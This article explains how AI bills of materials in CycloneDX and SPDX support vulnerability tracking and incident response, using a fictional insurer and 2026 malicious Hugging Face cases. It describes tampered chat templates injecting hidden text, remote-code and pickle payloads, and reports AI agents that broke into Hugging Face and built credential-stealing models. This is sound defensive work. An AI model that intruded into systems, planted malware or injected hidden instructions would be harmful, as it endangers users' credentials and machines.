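# Using AI component inventories for vulnerability tracking and incident response

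## What an AI inventory records and how an exposure search uses it

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a machine-readable list of an AI system's components and the relations between them. It grew out of the software bill of materials (SBOM), the equivalent list for ordinary software, which records libraries and their versions. An AIBOM adds the model, the files distributed with it, the datasets used to train it and the earlier models it was derived from.

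Organizations keep these lists for licensing, for regulators and for reproducing their own results. Security teams want them for exposure searches. When someone announces that a model on a public site carries malicious code, that a dataset contains poisoned examples, or that a popular library for loading models has a vulnerability, the security team has to find every deployment that contains the affected component or once used it. An AIBOM helps with this search only if someone filled in the field the search relies on.

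Two formats matter most in practice. CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a non-profit that works on software security, and its users call an AIBOM an ML-BOM. Ecma International published version 1.7 as an international standard in *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025). SPDX (System Package Data Exchange) is a project of the Linux Foundation. Grác and Ukrop write in *Unpacking AI's black box* that no AIBOM standard has broad adoption yet. They also describe another effort, under the research organization MITRE, whose fields were still unsettled.

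### The parts of a model that can be bad

A model is stored on disk as a folder of files. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, keeps each model in a repository under the version-control system Git. Each saved state of a repository is called a revision, and Git identifies it by a commit hash. CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, from March 2026, uses the Alibaba Cloud model Qwen-7B as its running example. The Qwen-7B repository contains eight weight files, a configuration file, a file of generation settings, and Python code for both the configuration and the tokenizer.

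A model's weights are the numbers that training produced, and a checkpoint is a saved set of them. A checkpoint can be harmful because an attacker trained the model to misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase, or because the file itself runs code. Python's pickle format, common in older checkpoints, lets a file execute commands when a program opens it. The newer safetensors format prevents this by holding only numbers and a short header, but it doesn't protect against a model trained to misbehave.

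The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered pieces that the model reads. Someone who edits its vocabulary can alter the model's input and output without changing the weights. The chat template is a small program that formats a conversation before the model reads it, so a tampered template can add instructions that the user never sees. The configuration determines which classes and settings the loading program uses. It can also point to Python code in the repository, which runs with the loading program's permissions.

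An adapter is a small set of extra weights that loads with a base model and changes its behaviour, so a bad adapter makes the combined model bad even if the base model is clean. Training data usually isn't in the folder, but its effects persist in the weights. The loading software is the set of libraries that read the files and run the model. These are ordinary packages with the usual kinds of bugs, and a standard SBOM already covers them.

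### What CycloneDX and SPDX record

CycloneDX treats everything in an inventory as a component with a type. Version 1.7 includes the types `machine-learning-model` and `data`, which is for "a collection of discrete values that convey information". A component can have a name, a version, a package URL (a standard text identifier) and any number of file hashes. A file hash is a fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, so any change to the file changes the hash. Version 1.7 accepts fourteen hash algorithms.

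The model's lineage (the models and datasets it came from) goes in two places. In `pedigree`, `ancestors` lists the components the model derives from, `descendants` lists those derived from it, and `variants` lists those clearly related to it in an unknown way. Training data goes in `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets`, where the record's author can either describe a dataset directly or reference a separate component of type `data`. The reference is CycloneDX's preferred option for security work because a separate component can have its own identifier and history.

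SPDX 3, by contrast, is a graph of elements connected by typed relationships. SPDX divides the specification into nine profiles, of which only Core is mandatory. The AI profile covers a model's type, hyperparameters, metrics and energy use, and the Dataset profile covers a dataset's sources, collection and availability. SPDX's *RelationshipType* defines the relationships. `trainedOn` and `testedOn` link from a model to its data, and `hasDataFile` links from a program to a file it uses, such as a model file. `descendantOf`, `ancestorOf` and `hasVariant` record lineage. The `verifiedUsing` property holds hashes. External identifiers go in `externalIdentifier`, which SPDX (2024) allows on files, packages and vulnerabilities.

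The parts of a model map onto the two formats roughly as follows.

| Part | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model component, or one component per file, with `hashes` | AI package and its files, with `verifiedUsing` |
| Tokenizer | Component with a tokenizer property | File under `contains` |
| Chat template | Component, or a property with the template's name | File under `contains` or `configures` |
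| Configuration | File component | File under `configures` |
| Repository code | File or library component | File under `contains` |
| Adapter | Model component with the base in `pedigree.ancestors` | `descendantOf` from adapter to base |
| Training data | `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets` | `trainedOn` |
| Loading software | Library or framework component | `dependsOn` |

There is a field for nearly everything, but records don't have to fill them all. The conformance rules in SPDX's AI profile require exactly two relationships per model, one for the licence its makers declared and one for the licence the record's author concluded. They don't require a hash, a revision or training data. The minimal example from the SPDX AI Working Group describes a sentiment classifier and includes an F1 score to seven decimal places and an energy figure per inference, but no commit or hash. A record can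 therefore satisfy the profile and still be useless to an analyst searching for a malicious file by its hash.

The CycloneDX examples have similar gaps. In the sample record for a text-to-speech model, the ancestor has a name and the version number 0.9.0, and the training dataset has the version "SNAPSHOT". The guide's example of a fine-tuned Llama model lists the Meta base model without a revision. For Qwen-7B's chat template, the guide suggests a property with the value "ChatML", the name of a common layout. That label would still be accurate if an attacker added a line to the template. The guide also recommends the better option of listing templates as components, which can have hashes, but people copy examples.

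Component types are inconsistent too. The guide's Qwen-7B entry lists the weights as `data`, with the subtype `dataset`, while a single-file model in the GGUF format is listed as a `machine-learning-model`. A query for datasets in such an inventory would return weights.

Both formats are still changing. SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1 in January 2026, for testing only, and SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026) listed no final release as of 12 October. CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma to approve it in December.

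### Package URLs for models

A package URL, or purl, is an identifier written as one line of text. Ecma International's *Package-URL specification* gives it seven parts: a scheme, a type, a namespace, a name, a version, optional qualifiers and an optional path inside the package. A Hugging Face model's purl has the form `pkg:huggingface/owner/model@commit`. Package URL's *PURL TYPES* defines the owner and model name as case sensitive and the version as the Git commit hash in lower case. A qualifier can specify a different host.

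The definition mentions only model repositories, but CycloneDX's guide uses the same type for datasets too. A model and a dataset on Hugging Face may have the same owner and name, in which case their identifiers would differ only in the commit. Separately, a GitHub user reported that one repository may hold the same model for PyTorch, TensorFlow and other frameworks, and that the type offered no way to tell them apart. CycloneDX works around this by using the identifier's path part, which adds `#` and a file name after the commit.

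Models in a private registry need a different identifier. The package URL type for the registry software MLflow uses MLflow's own version numbers, so version 3 of a fraud model becomes `pkg:mlflow/creditfraud@3` plus the registry's address. This identifier doesn't show where the weights came from. If the team downloaded them from Hugging Face, the inventory shows that only if somebody recorded the Hugging Face model as an ancestor.

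### One company, three deployments

Brackwell Mutual is a fictional insurance company with three AI systems. Deployment A summarizes letters from claimants, and Deployment B sorts incoming mail. Both run `example-lab/letters-7b`, a fictional open model that Brackwell's engineers download from Hugging Face. Deployment C answers customers' questions by calling a hosted model through an outside provider's API.

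For deployment A the engineers record the repository, the revision and the file hashes. Shortened a little, the record in CycloneDX form is this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "metadata": { "lifecycles": [ { "phase": "build" } ] },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "example-lab/letters-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/letters-7b@3f9c1e7a5b2d4860c1f7e93ab6d504287ce1f09b",
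      "pedigree": { "ancestors": [ {
        "type": "machine-learning-model",
        "name": "example-lab/base-7b",
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/example-lab/base-7b@b84d02f6e17c395a0d6be2f8417393c5fa60de12"
      } ] },
      "modelCard": { "modelParameters": {
        "datasets": [ { "ref": "letters-data" } ]
      } },
      "components": [
        { "type": "file", "name": "model.safetensors",
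          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256",
            "content": "9a41c07be25d8f3360b7ce1294fa5d0871e6b3c95a0f248dd83b17fe4c60a925" } ] },
        { "type": "file", "name": "chat_template.jinja",
          "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256",
            "content": "c7205e9fb1463ad80e92fd7b35c86a144db8f06139ea75c2206f9be41758d3ac" } ] }
      ]
    },
    { "type": "data", "bom-ref": "letters-data", "name": "example-lab/public-letters" }
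  ]
}
```

The only useful entry in Deployment B's record is the name `example-lab/letters-7b`. The deployment's start-up script downloads that repository from Hugging Face without specifying a revision, so it gets the newest version available that day.

Deployment C's record contains the provider's name, the API address and the name under which the provider sells the model. Brackwell has no files to hash, and the provider can change the weights behind that name at any time. The security firm Trail of Bits raised this gap in 2024 in *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, warning that the proposed AIBOM would miss prediction APIs, the usual way to use large language models. The SPDX 3.1 draft partly addresses this gap. Bennet (2026), in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*, lists a new Service profile and describes fields for subscription terms, deployment configuration and usage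 in cloud systems where package lists are inadequate. Those fields would help Brackwell find everything that calls the provider, but would not give it the provider's weights.

### From a disclosure to a component

An exposure search is a chain of joins in the database sense: each step matches a value in one list against the same value in another. The chain runs

disclosure → identifier → component → build → running deployment → owner → action

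and one missing value anywhere stops it.

The first join starts from whatever the discloser published. For ordinary software, that is usually an advisory with a CVE identifier, the public name for a disclosed vulnerability. SPDX's example of a vulnerability entry, for a flaw in the JavaScript package elliptic, links the CVE identifier to one from GitHub and one from the security firm Snyk, so a tool given any of the three can find the others. Models mostly lack such advisories and linked identifiers, and people disagree about whether models should get CVE identifiers at all. Trail of Bits said that a robust database of model flaws was "sorely needed" and complained that the proposed ones had no strong definition of an AI vulnerability. The disclosure of a malicious model may be just a blog post that mentions a repository name, in which case an analyst has to work out the identifier from the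 text by hand.

Even a good identifier can be copied incorrectly. The elliptic example in the SPDX specification gives the identifier as CVE-2020-2849, but its links lead to CVE-2020-28498. CycloneDX's guide prints a 39-character commit hash for the model distilbert-base-uncased, while Package URL's list has 40 characters. Both identifiers are missing their last character, so an exact comparison would fail, and the analyst would see only an empty or wrong result.

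An exposure search can match an identifier to a component by name, revision or file hash. Suppose somebody reports that `example-lab/letters-7b` carried a tampered chat template for two weeks.

A search by name returns deployments A and B. It takes little effort and works on even the least detailed record, so it is probably the right first search. But the name covers every version the repository has ever had, so Brackwell would learn that deployment B uses the repository but not whether it ever fetched the bad template. A name search also misses a copy under another account, or one that a colleague imported into the private registry under a different name.

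A search by revision shows whether deployment A is exposed, because its record has the full commit hash. But a commit hash identifies a whole state of the repository, and the bad file may be in many of them. If the attacker changed the template in one commit and the owner repaired it five commits later, five revisions contain the bad template. If the disclosure names only the first, the search will miss a deployment pinned to the fourth. In the Qwen-7B example in CycloneDX's guide, the individual files also carry different commit hashes from the model as a whole, apparently because each file has the commit that last changed it. One file can therefore have two legitimate purls, and a plain text search for one will not return the other.

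A search by file hash doesn't depend on names or repositories. If the discloser published the template's SHA-256 hash, Brackwell can compare it with the second hash in deployment A's record and get a definite answer. A search for the same hash would also find a copy on another site or in the private registry. This works even without an inventory, because an administrator can hash the model files on every server and compare the results with the published hash. The search fails if the bytes change at all. If someone converts a bad model to another format or quantizes it (stores the weights at lower precision to save memory), the new file has a different hash but may have the same fault, and only lineage connects it to the original.

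Tracing a disclosure about training data requires lineage from the start. The analyst looks for the dataset in `modelCard.modelParameters.datasets`, then follows `pedigree.ancestors` to the base model, whose record is also needed. Deployment A's record lists the data behind `letters-7b` but not the data behind `base-7b`, and often nobody at Brackwell could supply it. Grác and Ukrop point out that some details of a training run are available only during the run, and that the company that holds the facts about a fine-tune may not be the one that made the base model. They add that most users who receive an AIBOM cannot check it against what the vendor shipped. Without that check, users cannot tell whether an ancestor field is wrong.

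### From a component to a running system

The next join links the component to the builds that include it. A build here is the packaged application, usually a container image. Because model files are large, many teams leave them out of the image and fetch them at start-up or attach them from shared storage. An inventory tool that scans such an image will list the library that loads the model but not the model itself. CycloneDX 1.7 can record this arrangement with `isExternal`, which marks a component that the environment is supposed to provide, and SPDX can record it with the relationship `hasProvidedDependency`. CycloneDX also lets an external component have a version range instead of a single version. A range shows which versions the application would accept, but the analyst still has to find out which one it got.

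The next step is to match the build to the running deployment, which is where a careful record most easily goes wrong. CycloneDX distinguishes records by the phase in which they were made. A `build` record lists what went into the package, while an `operations` record lists what is running. For deployment B, the two can differ after any restart, so two copies from the same build, one started on Monday and the other on Thursday, may hold different weights. Deployment A is safer because its engineers pinned the revision, but an operator can still add an adapter, override the chat template or upgrade the loading library after the build. The build record would still describe the build correctly, but it would not include those changes.

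The remedy is to record the revision and the file hashes when the program loads the model. A plain start-up log with the repository, commit, file hashes and date would answer most questions about deployments A and B as well as a formal AIBOM would. The log would not include the model's lineage or training data, because a team can't learn them from the download. The case for using an AIBOM format is stronger for those fields.

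Past use also matters, because if a checkpoint ran malicious code in March, the team still has a problem in June even if it replaced the checkpoint in April. Under the CycloneDX rules, a system that receives several versions of one record should use the most recent. That is sensible for showing what is in use now, but a tool that also deletes the older versions destroys the only evidence of what ran in March.

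CycloneDX has fields for a component's supplier, manufacturer, authors and publisher, some with e-mail addresses, but these all identify upstream parties, not the owner of a deployment. For Qwen-7B, the guide lists Alibaba Cloud as the manufacturer and Hugging Face as the supplier, and neither can switch off a server in Brackwell's data centre. Brackwell itself has to record which team runs deployment A, either as a custom property in the inventory record or in a separate service catalogue. Such catalogues go out of date when, for example, a team changes its name or an engineer leaves.

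The owner's next step depends on which part was bad, which is a good reason to record the parts separately. If the loading software has a flaw, the owner upgrades it, unless the supplier has confirmed in a VEX statement (a machine-readable notice of whether a vulnerability affects a product) that the flaw does no harm in that product. If a template was tampered with, the owner restores the file from a good revision and reviews what the system produced while the tampered one was in use. If a checkpoint ran code when it loaded, deleting the checkpoint doesn't undo what the code did, so the owner has to treat the machine as compromised and replace every password and key that was on it. Poisoned training data can't be patched, so the owner has to retrain the model or use another one. For deployment C, Brackwell can stop calling the API, or write to the provider and wait for an answer.

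## Tracing exposure after fake models were removed from Hugging Face in 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and redacts personal information in text. Its Hugging Face repository is `openai/privacy-filter`. Within a few weeks someone had created `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` and copied OpenAI's description almost word for word. On 7 May the AI security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in the fake repository, as described in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). By then the fake was first on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Hugging Face had removed it by the next morning.

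The fake description differed from the real one in its instructions, which told users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows, or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. The loader printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and passed it to PowerShell, the Windows command shell. That command led to an infostealer, a program that copies saved passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and login keys and uploads them. On Linux and macOS, the PowerShell call failed silently.

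The infostealer was never in the repository. The attacker could replace it by editing the text on the sharing site, without making a new commit, so an analyst can't determine which program a victim received, even from a full commit hash. The weights were irrelevant because the infostealer could steal every password on the machine without the victim loading a model.

Of the 667 accounts that left likes, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, and some of them also followed an account called `anthfu`. HiddenLayer found six more repositories there, all uploaded on 24 April, with names like `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro` and `anthfu/Bonsai-8B-gguf`. Their loader was nearly identical and fetched its command from the same address.

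### What the advisory gave defenders

HiddenLayer published the first version of its advisory on the afternoon of 7 May, while the fake was still online. That version covered one repository, but the 8 May version covered seven. A team that searched only on the first evening would have missed anyone who had downloaded from `anthfu` in the previous two weeks. HiddenLayer at first recommended changing credentials and running a full antivirus scan, but by the next day it preferred wiping the machine. Analysts have to repeat the search whenever an advisory expands, which is easier if the inventory supports saved queries.

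The later version contained these identifiers and traces:

| Published by HiddenLayer | Where an analyst can look for it |
|---|---|
| Seven repository names | Inventories, download folders, Git settings, mirror logs |
| SHA-256 hashes of two versions of `loader.py`, of `start.bat` and `update.bat`, and of two Windows programs | Disks and endpoint security tools |
| Three domains, one IP address and the address of the shared text | Logs of domain lookups, firewalls and web proxies |
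| Two temporary file paths and a name pattern for a scheduled task | Windows machines |

The advisory contained no CVE identifier, commit hash or weight-file hash. Organizations therefore could not search by revision from the advisory alone, and they could search by file hash only for scripts and programs.

The missing weight hash may not matter. If the attacker copied OpenAI's weights along with its description, their hash would match every legitimate copy of Privacy Filter, and an AIBOM that recorded only the weight files would look the same for the real model and the fake. Both also share the component name `privacy-filter`, but the owner's name in the package URL separates `pkg:huggingface/openai/privacy-filter` from `pkg:huggingface/Open-OSS/privacy-filter`.

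An older case shows that an inventory can be searched for published model hashes only if it records the same type of hash. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two Hugging Face models whose pickle files opened a connection that gave an attacker control of the machine. The firm called the technique nullifAI because the files got past Hugging Face's scanner. It had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours. The advisory listed four SHA-1 hashes of model files. Brackwell Mutual's record for deployment A contains SHA-256 hashes, and nobody can convert one type into the other without the file. A search of the inventory would have found no match even if Brackwell had the model, and someone would have had to compute SHA-1 hashes from the files.

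### What 244,000 downloads means

The download figure is a poor guide to how many people were affected. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts every web request for certain files in a repository, by default `config.json`. This includes HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching the file. *Publisher Analytics* adds that download figures are not deduplicated by user. For datasets, however, *Datasets Download Stats* says that everything one IP address fetches within five minutes counts as a single download.

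The 244,000 requests over 18 hours average a little under four a second, which one script on one rented server could produce. HiddenLayer thought the numbers were almost certainly inflated to make the repository look legitimate. The likes came from machine-made accounts, which also suggests inflation.

The count can also be too low. According to an answer on Hugging Face's forum, under *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, repeat runs use the copy already on the machine and add nothing to the count, and a Git clone counts only if it fetches the counted file. The fake description told people to clone the repository, so some victims may be missing from the 244,000. The counters also sometimes fall, as users reported in July 2026 in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*.

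Nobody can reliably convert such a figure into a number of infected machines. Someone at Brackwell who reads it in the news should treat it only as a reason to search.

### What Hugging Face keeps and whom it tells

Hugging Face served the files, but its documentation doesn't describe any warning to the people who downloaded them. Hugging Face's *Notifications* covers mentions, comments, discussions and pull requests (proposed changes). Users can watch an account or an organization but not a single repository, and a removal is not among the events that trigger a notice. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which someone watching the attacker's account might have seen. Hugging Face may have server logs that identify some downloaders, and it may contact people privately, but an organization can't rely on being contacted.

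Hugging Face's *Download Analytics*, available to paying customers, shows an organization's administrators how many bytes each member downloaded and the date of the member's last download. Hugging Face keeps the underlying measurements for 90 days. The data doesn't identify repositories, revisions or files, so it couldn't show that a Brackwell employee had downloaded the fake model.

Hugging Face offers logs of individual requests, as a paid extra, to the organization that published the model, which for a malicious repository is the attacker. Even an honest publisher couldn't use the logs to warn users, because Hugging Face replaces each user's ID or IP address with a hash that the publisher cannot reverse.

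Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives as a dataset tagged "legal", but its documentation describes no similar list of malware removals. Defenders could search for `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` because HiddenLayer had published the name. If Hugging Face removes a malicious repository that no outside firm has written about, people who used the repository may never learn why it disappeared.

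Brackwell could at least notice a removal by running a weekly script that checks the hub for every repository in its inventory and reports any it can no longer reach. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.hf_api* includes a `disabled` property for repositories, which might explain some of the failures. But one of the error messages in the same code covers both a repository that doesn't exist and one that the user has no permission to see. The script would also raise false alarms, since people delete, rename and hide their own models for ordinary reasons. It would still be worth an afternoon's work, and it needs only a list of repository names, so a text file would work as well as an AIBOM.

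Copies of files removed from Hugging Face sometimes survive elsewhere. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) describes an AI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 and stored its tools and stolen data in public repositories. Hugging Face had sent all the files from two of those repositories to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and VirusTotal's subscribers can still download them. HiddenLayer's monitoring had also catalogued the contents and commit histories of both repositories and retrieved 510 of 544 objects. An analyst who needs a hash or commit missing from an advisory could try VirusTotal and HiddenLayer, though whether this works depends on who had scanned or catalogued the repository before it was removed.

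### What stays on an organization's own machines

Most of the useful evidence is on the computers that downloaded the model. Programs that use Hugging Face's client library normally save downloads under `~/.cache/huggingface/hub`, in the layout described in Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache*. The fake would be in a folder called `models--Open-OSS--privacy-filter`. An administrator who can run commands across the company's computers can search them all for that folder at once, without an inventory. The search has to account for the environment variables `HF_HUB_CACHE` and `HF_HOME`, which change the cache's location.

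The folder also shows which revisions the machine downloaded. Its `snapshots` subfolder has one directory for each downloaded commit, named by the full commit hash, and the text file `refs/main` contains the commit that the main branch pointed to at the last download. These records stay on the machine after the hub page is removed. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the cache also keeps the old version of a file when a program fetches a newer one. For a deployment like B, which fetches whatever is newest, the cache can be a better record of what ran than anything in the inventory.

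The library names the files in its cache by hash, using SHA-1 for small files and SHA-256 for large ones. HiddenLayer published SHA-256 hashes of small scripts, so an analyst who searched the file names for those values would find nothing and might wrongly declare the machine clean. The search has to compute the SHA-256 of each file's contents. On Windows machines that don't support symbolic links, the library puts ordinary copies of the files in `snapshots` and nothing in the hash-named store. Analysts would probably see this layout often, since the infostealer ran only on Windows.

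A search of the Hugging Face cache would miss anyone who followed the fake instructions exactly, because `git clone` ignores the cache and puts the files in the user's current directory. But Git records the source address in `.git/config` inside the clone, so searching those files for the seven repository names would find every clone that its owner hadn't deleted.

Some companies route downloads through an internal mirror, such as JFrog's widely used Artifactory, which can keep a copy of each file and a log of who requested it. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* instructs each user to point the Hugging Face library to the mirror by setting the `HF_ENDPOINT` variable. A laptop without that setting downloads directly from the public hub, and so does a Git clone from a full huggingface.co address. The mirror's log is therefore complete only if the firewall blocks direct downloads. If it does,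 the log is probably the best single source for an exposure search, better than the AIBOM, because it includes models that people tried once and never deployed.

Traffic to Hugging Face is encrypted, so unless the company decrypts it, ordinary network logs show that a laptop contacted huggingface.co but not which repository it requested. In a company with data scientists, that contact is routine and doesn't help identify exposed machines. Connections to the attacker's own domains, such as `api.eth-fastscan.org`, are much better evidence because innocent programs have no reason to make them.

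Endpoint security tools, which record the files and programs on each computer, can often find a file's hash after the user has deleted the file. But searching by hash finds only the versions whose hashes somebody has published. HiddenLayer listed one hash for `update.bat` but noted that the file changed slightly over time.

### Evidence that the code ran

Finding the fake on a disk establishes that somebody downloaded it. Whether the loader ran, and how far it got, depends on different traces:

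1. A connection to the address of the shared text suggests that `loader.py` ran. On Linux or macOS the attack ended there. The text-sharing site is a public service, so a log that contains only its domain is weak evidence.
2. A connection to `api.eth-fastscan.org` means that the PowerShell command ran as well, and that the machine asked for `update.bat` or the infostealer.
3. A connection to `recargapopular.com` probably means that stolen data left the machine. HiddenLayer saw the infostealer upload to that domain when it ran the program in a test environment.

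A machine without these traces may still have been infected. `update.bat` created a scheduled task to start the infostealer and deleted the task seconds later. A helper script was written to remove itself and the antivirus exception that the attacker had added. The infostealer also tried to switch off Windows event tracing. If a laptop was on a home network, its activity may never have reached the company's logs. HiddenLayer therefore advises anyone who ran any file from the repository on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised. The quickest way to find those people may be to send all staff the seven names and ask whether they ran any of them.

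An AIBOM is little help in determining whether an employee ran a batch file, because it only lists components.

### Brackwell's search

Suppose Brackwell's engineers have added OpenAI's genuine Privacy Filter to deployments A and B to remove names and addresses from letters before its models process them. On 8 May an analyst searches the inventory for the seven repository names.

Deployment A takes a minute. Its record has the full package URL with the owner `openai`, so the analyst can rule it out.

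Deployment B's record has only the name `privacy-filter`, which doesn't identify the repository's owner. The analyst checks the start-up script, which must include the owner's name to download the model, and finds `openai`. If the script had named the fake, the next restart would have failed because the repository was gone, and this would also have alerted Brackwell. A restart could also wipe the container's temporary disk, including the Hugging Face cache, so the analyst should copy the cache folder before anyone restarts the container. Even if deployment B had used the fake, the attack would probably have failed, because loading a model's weights through the standard library doesn't run a separate script from the same repository, and the container runs Linux.

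For deployment C the analyst can only ask the provider, which may well use some privacy model of its own on customers' text.

All three deployments look fine, but Brackwell may still have had data stolen. Suppose a data scientist was comparing redaction tools on a Windows laptop on the evening of 7 May. She saw the fake at the top of the trending list, cloned it and ran `start.bat`. After watching some training output, she decided the tool was useless and deleted the folder. She never added the model to a project, so no build included it and inventory tools had nothing to scan. A search of the inventory would correctly return no matches, but it wouldn't show whether anyone at Brackwell had run the fake.

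Her laptop also held an SSH key for the servers that run deployment A. The infostealer looked for SSH keys, among other things, so deployment A is at risk even though its AIBOM is complete and lists nothing malicious. No field in the AIBOM points to her laptop. Brackwell might find the laptop through the domain logs, if she was connected to the company network, or through the endpoint tool or her reply to the message to staff. Brackwell then has to wipe the laptop, replace every credential that was on it, end her open browser sessions (a stolen session cookie can get past two-factor login), and check whether anyone has used the server key, and for what.

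For this disclosure, searching the domain logs for `api.eth-fastscan.org` was a better first step than checking the inventory. The search takes minutes and covers machines that nobody thinks of as part of an AI system. Even a perfect AIBOM for every deployment would have left out the laptop.

### The thirteen repositories of November

A case from 24 November 2026 is a fairer test of an inventory, because the malicious code ran when a program loaded the model. JFrog's researchers described it in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarizes their findings. An AI agent built for hacking created a fake model, `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, and uploaded it from a new account. Fourteen seconds later, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the code stole the agent's keys and posted them to Hugging Face.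 JFrog hasn't identified the person directing the agent.

The fake's `config.json` had an `auto_map` entry, which points transformers, a common library for loading models, to Python code in the repository. The library uses that code only if the program calling it has set `trust_remote_code=True`. With that setting, the attacker's code ran before the library read any weights. It collected passwords and keys from the server's environment, including the token that a container uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Two pickle files contained the same code, and the chat template contained a separate attempt to run commands.

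Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning about it. Of the 13 repositories Hugging Face disabled that day, two were lures, nine were malformed test repositories that the agent had used to probe a tokenizer loader, and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found both stores empty and knows of no real victim. This is better evidence than most disclosures provide, because investigators can rarely inspect where an attacker collects stolen data.

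Network logs were the strongest source in the Privacy Filter case but would have been weak here, because the code sent stolen data to Hugging Face as commits to the attacker's repository. On a server that downloads models from Hugging Face every day, those connections look normal unless a proxy records the type of request. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but blocking them from writing to it.

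An inventory could have traced this exposure well. A server that loads a model is a deployment, or at least a test of one, and a record made at load time would include the repository and commit. The account's name change complicates the search, because records from before and after the change could list different owners for the same account. A stranger may also be able to register an abandoned name later. The missing weights are a bigger problem, because an AIBOM that identifies models by hashes of their weight files has nothing to record for `mistral-7b-utterance`. Hashes of `config.json` and the Python files would work instead.

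JFrog also published two YARA rules, which are patterns that a scanner looks for inside files. An administrator can run them over every Hugging Face cache and shared model disk. Unlike a hash, a pattern can still match after the attacker changes a few bytes. The scan doesn't need an inventory, so it also finds models that someone downloaded and never recorded. It can't find files that are no longer on the disk.

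Analysts can tell whether the code ran more easily than they could for Privacy Filter, and the software entries in an inventory help. The code in the Python modules needed `trust_remote_code=True`. PyTorch 2.6 and later block the malicious pickle files by default. The template attack worked only on servers that render chat templates without the protection that transformers applies. An ordinary SBOM already lists the PyTorch version. An engineer can read the other two settings from the deployment's code or store them as custom properties in the AIBOM. If all three are safe, the analyst can say with some confidence that a server that loaded the first fake didn't run its code.

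Files on disk are less conclusive. The transformers library keeps Python code from model repositories in a second cache, `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, but a file can be there without having run. Kemerer (2026), in a vulnerability note from the CERT Coordination Center, describes a flaw in the function `load_custom_generate()`, which writes files to that folder before it checks whether the user trusts the repository. Kemerer also advises users to inspect or clear the folder periodically. This is good practice, but a team should save a list of the repositories and commits in the folder before clearing it, or it will lose that evidence.

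Containers can lose evidence even if nobody deletes it. JFrog's indicators include marker files that the malicious code left in `/tmp`, such as `/tmp/.exec-` followed by the machine's name. These files would show that the code ran. But a Brackwell engineer might have pointed deployment B's start-up script at `llama-3.2-1b-tuned` for an hour on 24 November and then changed it back. By the next morning, the container would have restarted and lost its temporary files and cache, the hub page would be gone, and the inventory would still list `letters-7b`. The analyst's best hope would be a start-up log of the models loaded, provided that the deployment had sent it to another machine.

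## Malicious GGUF files: changed revisions and copies on other hubs

On 26 November 2026, two days after Hugging Face disabled the hacking agent's thirteen repositories, an open-source security project called Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reported the results the next day. Five models were malicious, and by then they had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. All five used GGUF, a file format popular with people who run language models on their own computers.

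Local Model Watch reports in *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026) that 226,310 of the scanned repositories held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights. Malspark's scanner requested only the beginning and end of each file and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. A manual review then excluded research samples and repositories made for security testing.

Local Model Watch marked the story as unconfirmed because it relied on a single blog post. Since then, Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories for breaching its content policy, as Faisal (2026) reported on 28 November in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, and a German news site has found one of the malicious files on another hub. The list of repositories is therefore probably right, but the account of what the hidden program does still depends on Malspark's own analysis.

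Malspark counted five, while an earlier audit, *Canary*, counted 24 malicious templates in 185,000 GGUF models. The difference may come from the research samples that Malspark excluded, or from removals between the two scans. Düzgün's text makes clear that the "victims" in Malspark's title are downloads, not people.

### The layout of a GGUF file

Instead of the usual folder, GGML, the project behind GGUF, wanted a single file containing everything a program needs to load the model. The file has four parts, in this order:

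1. A header and a table of metadata, which are named values such as the model's name, architecture and licence. The chat template is one of these values, under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`.
2. A table of tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. It gives the position of each one.
3. Padding, which makes the weights start at a round position.
4. The tensors themselves, which take up nearly all of the file.

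Programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the data at the positions given in the tables. If somebody adds bytes after the last tensor, the model still loads without a warning and produces the same output. The safetensors loader rejects a file that has leftover bytes.

The template deserves as much attention as the weights because it runs on every prompt, not just once at loading (Elliott, 2026, *The Program You Never Read*). In llama.cpp and similar programs, it runs in a restricted engine, so it can't start other programs by itself. This restriction didn't stop the malicious templates, which worked by adding hidden text to the conversation.

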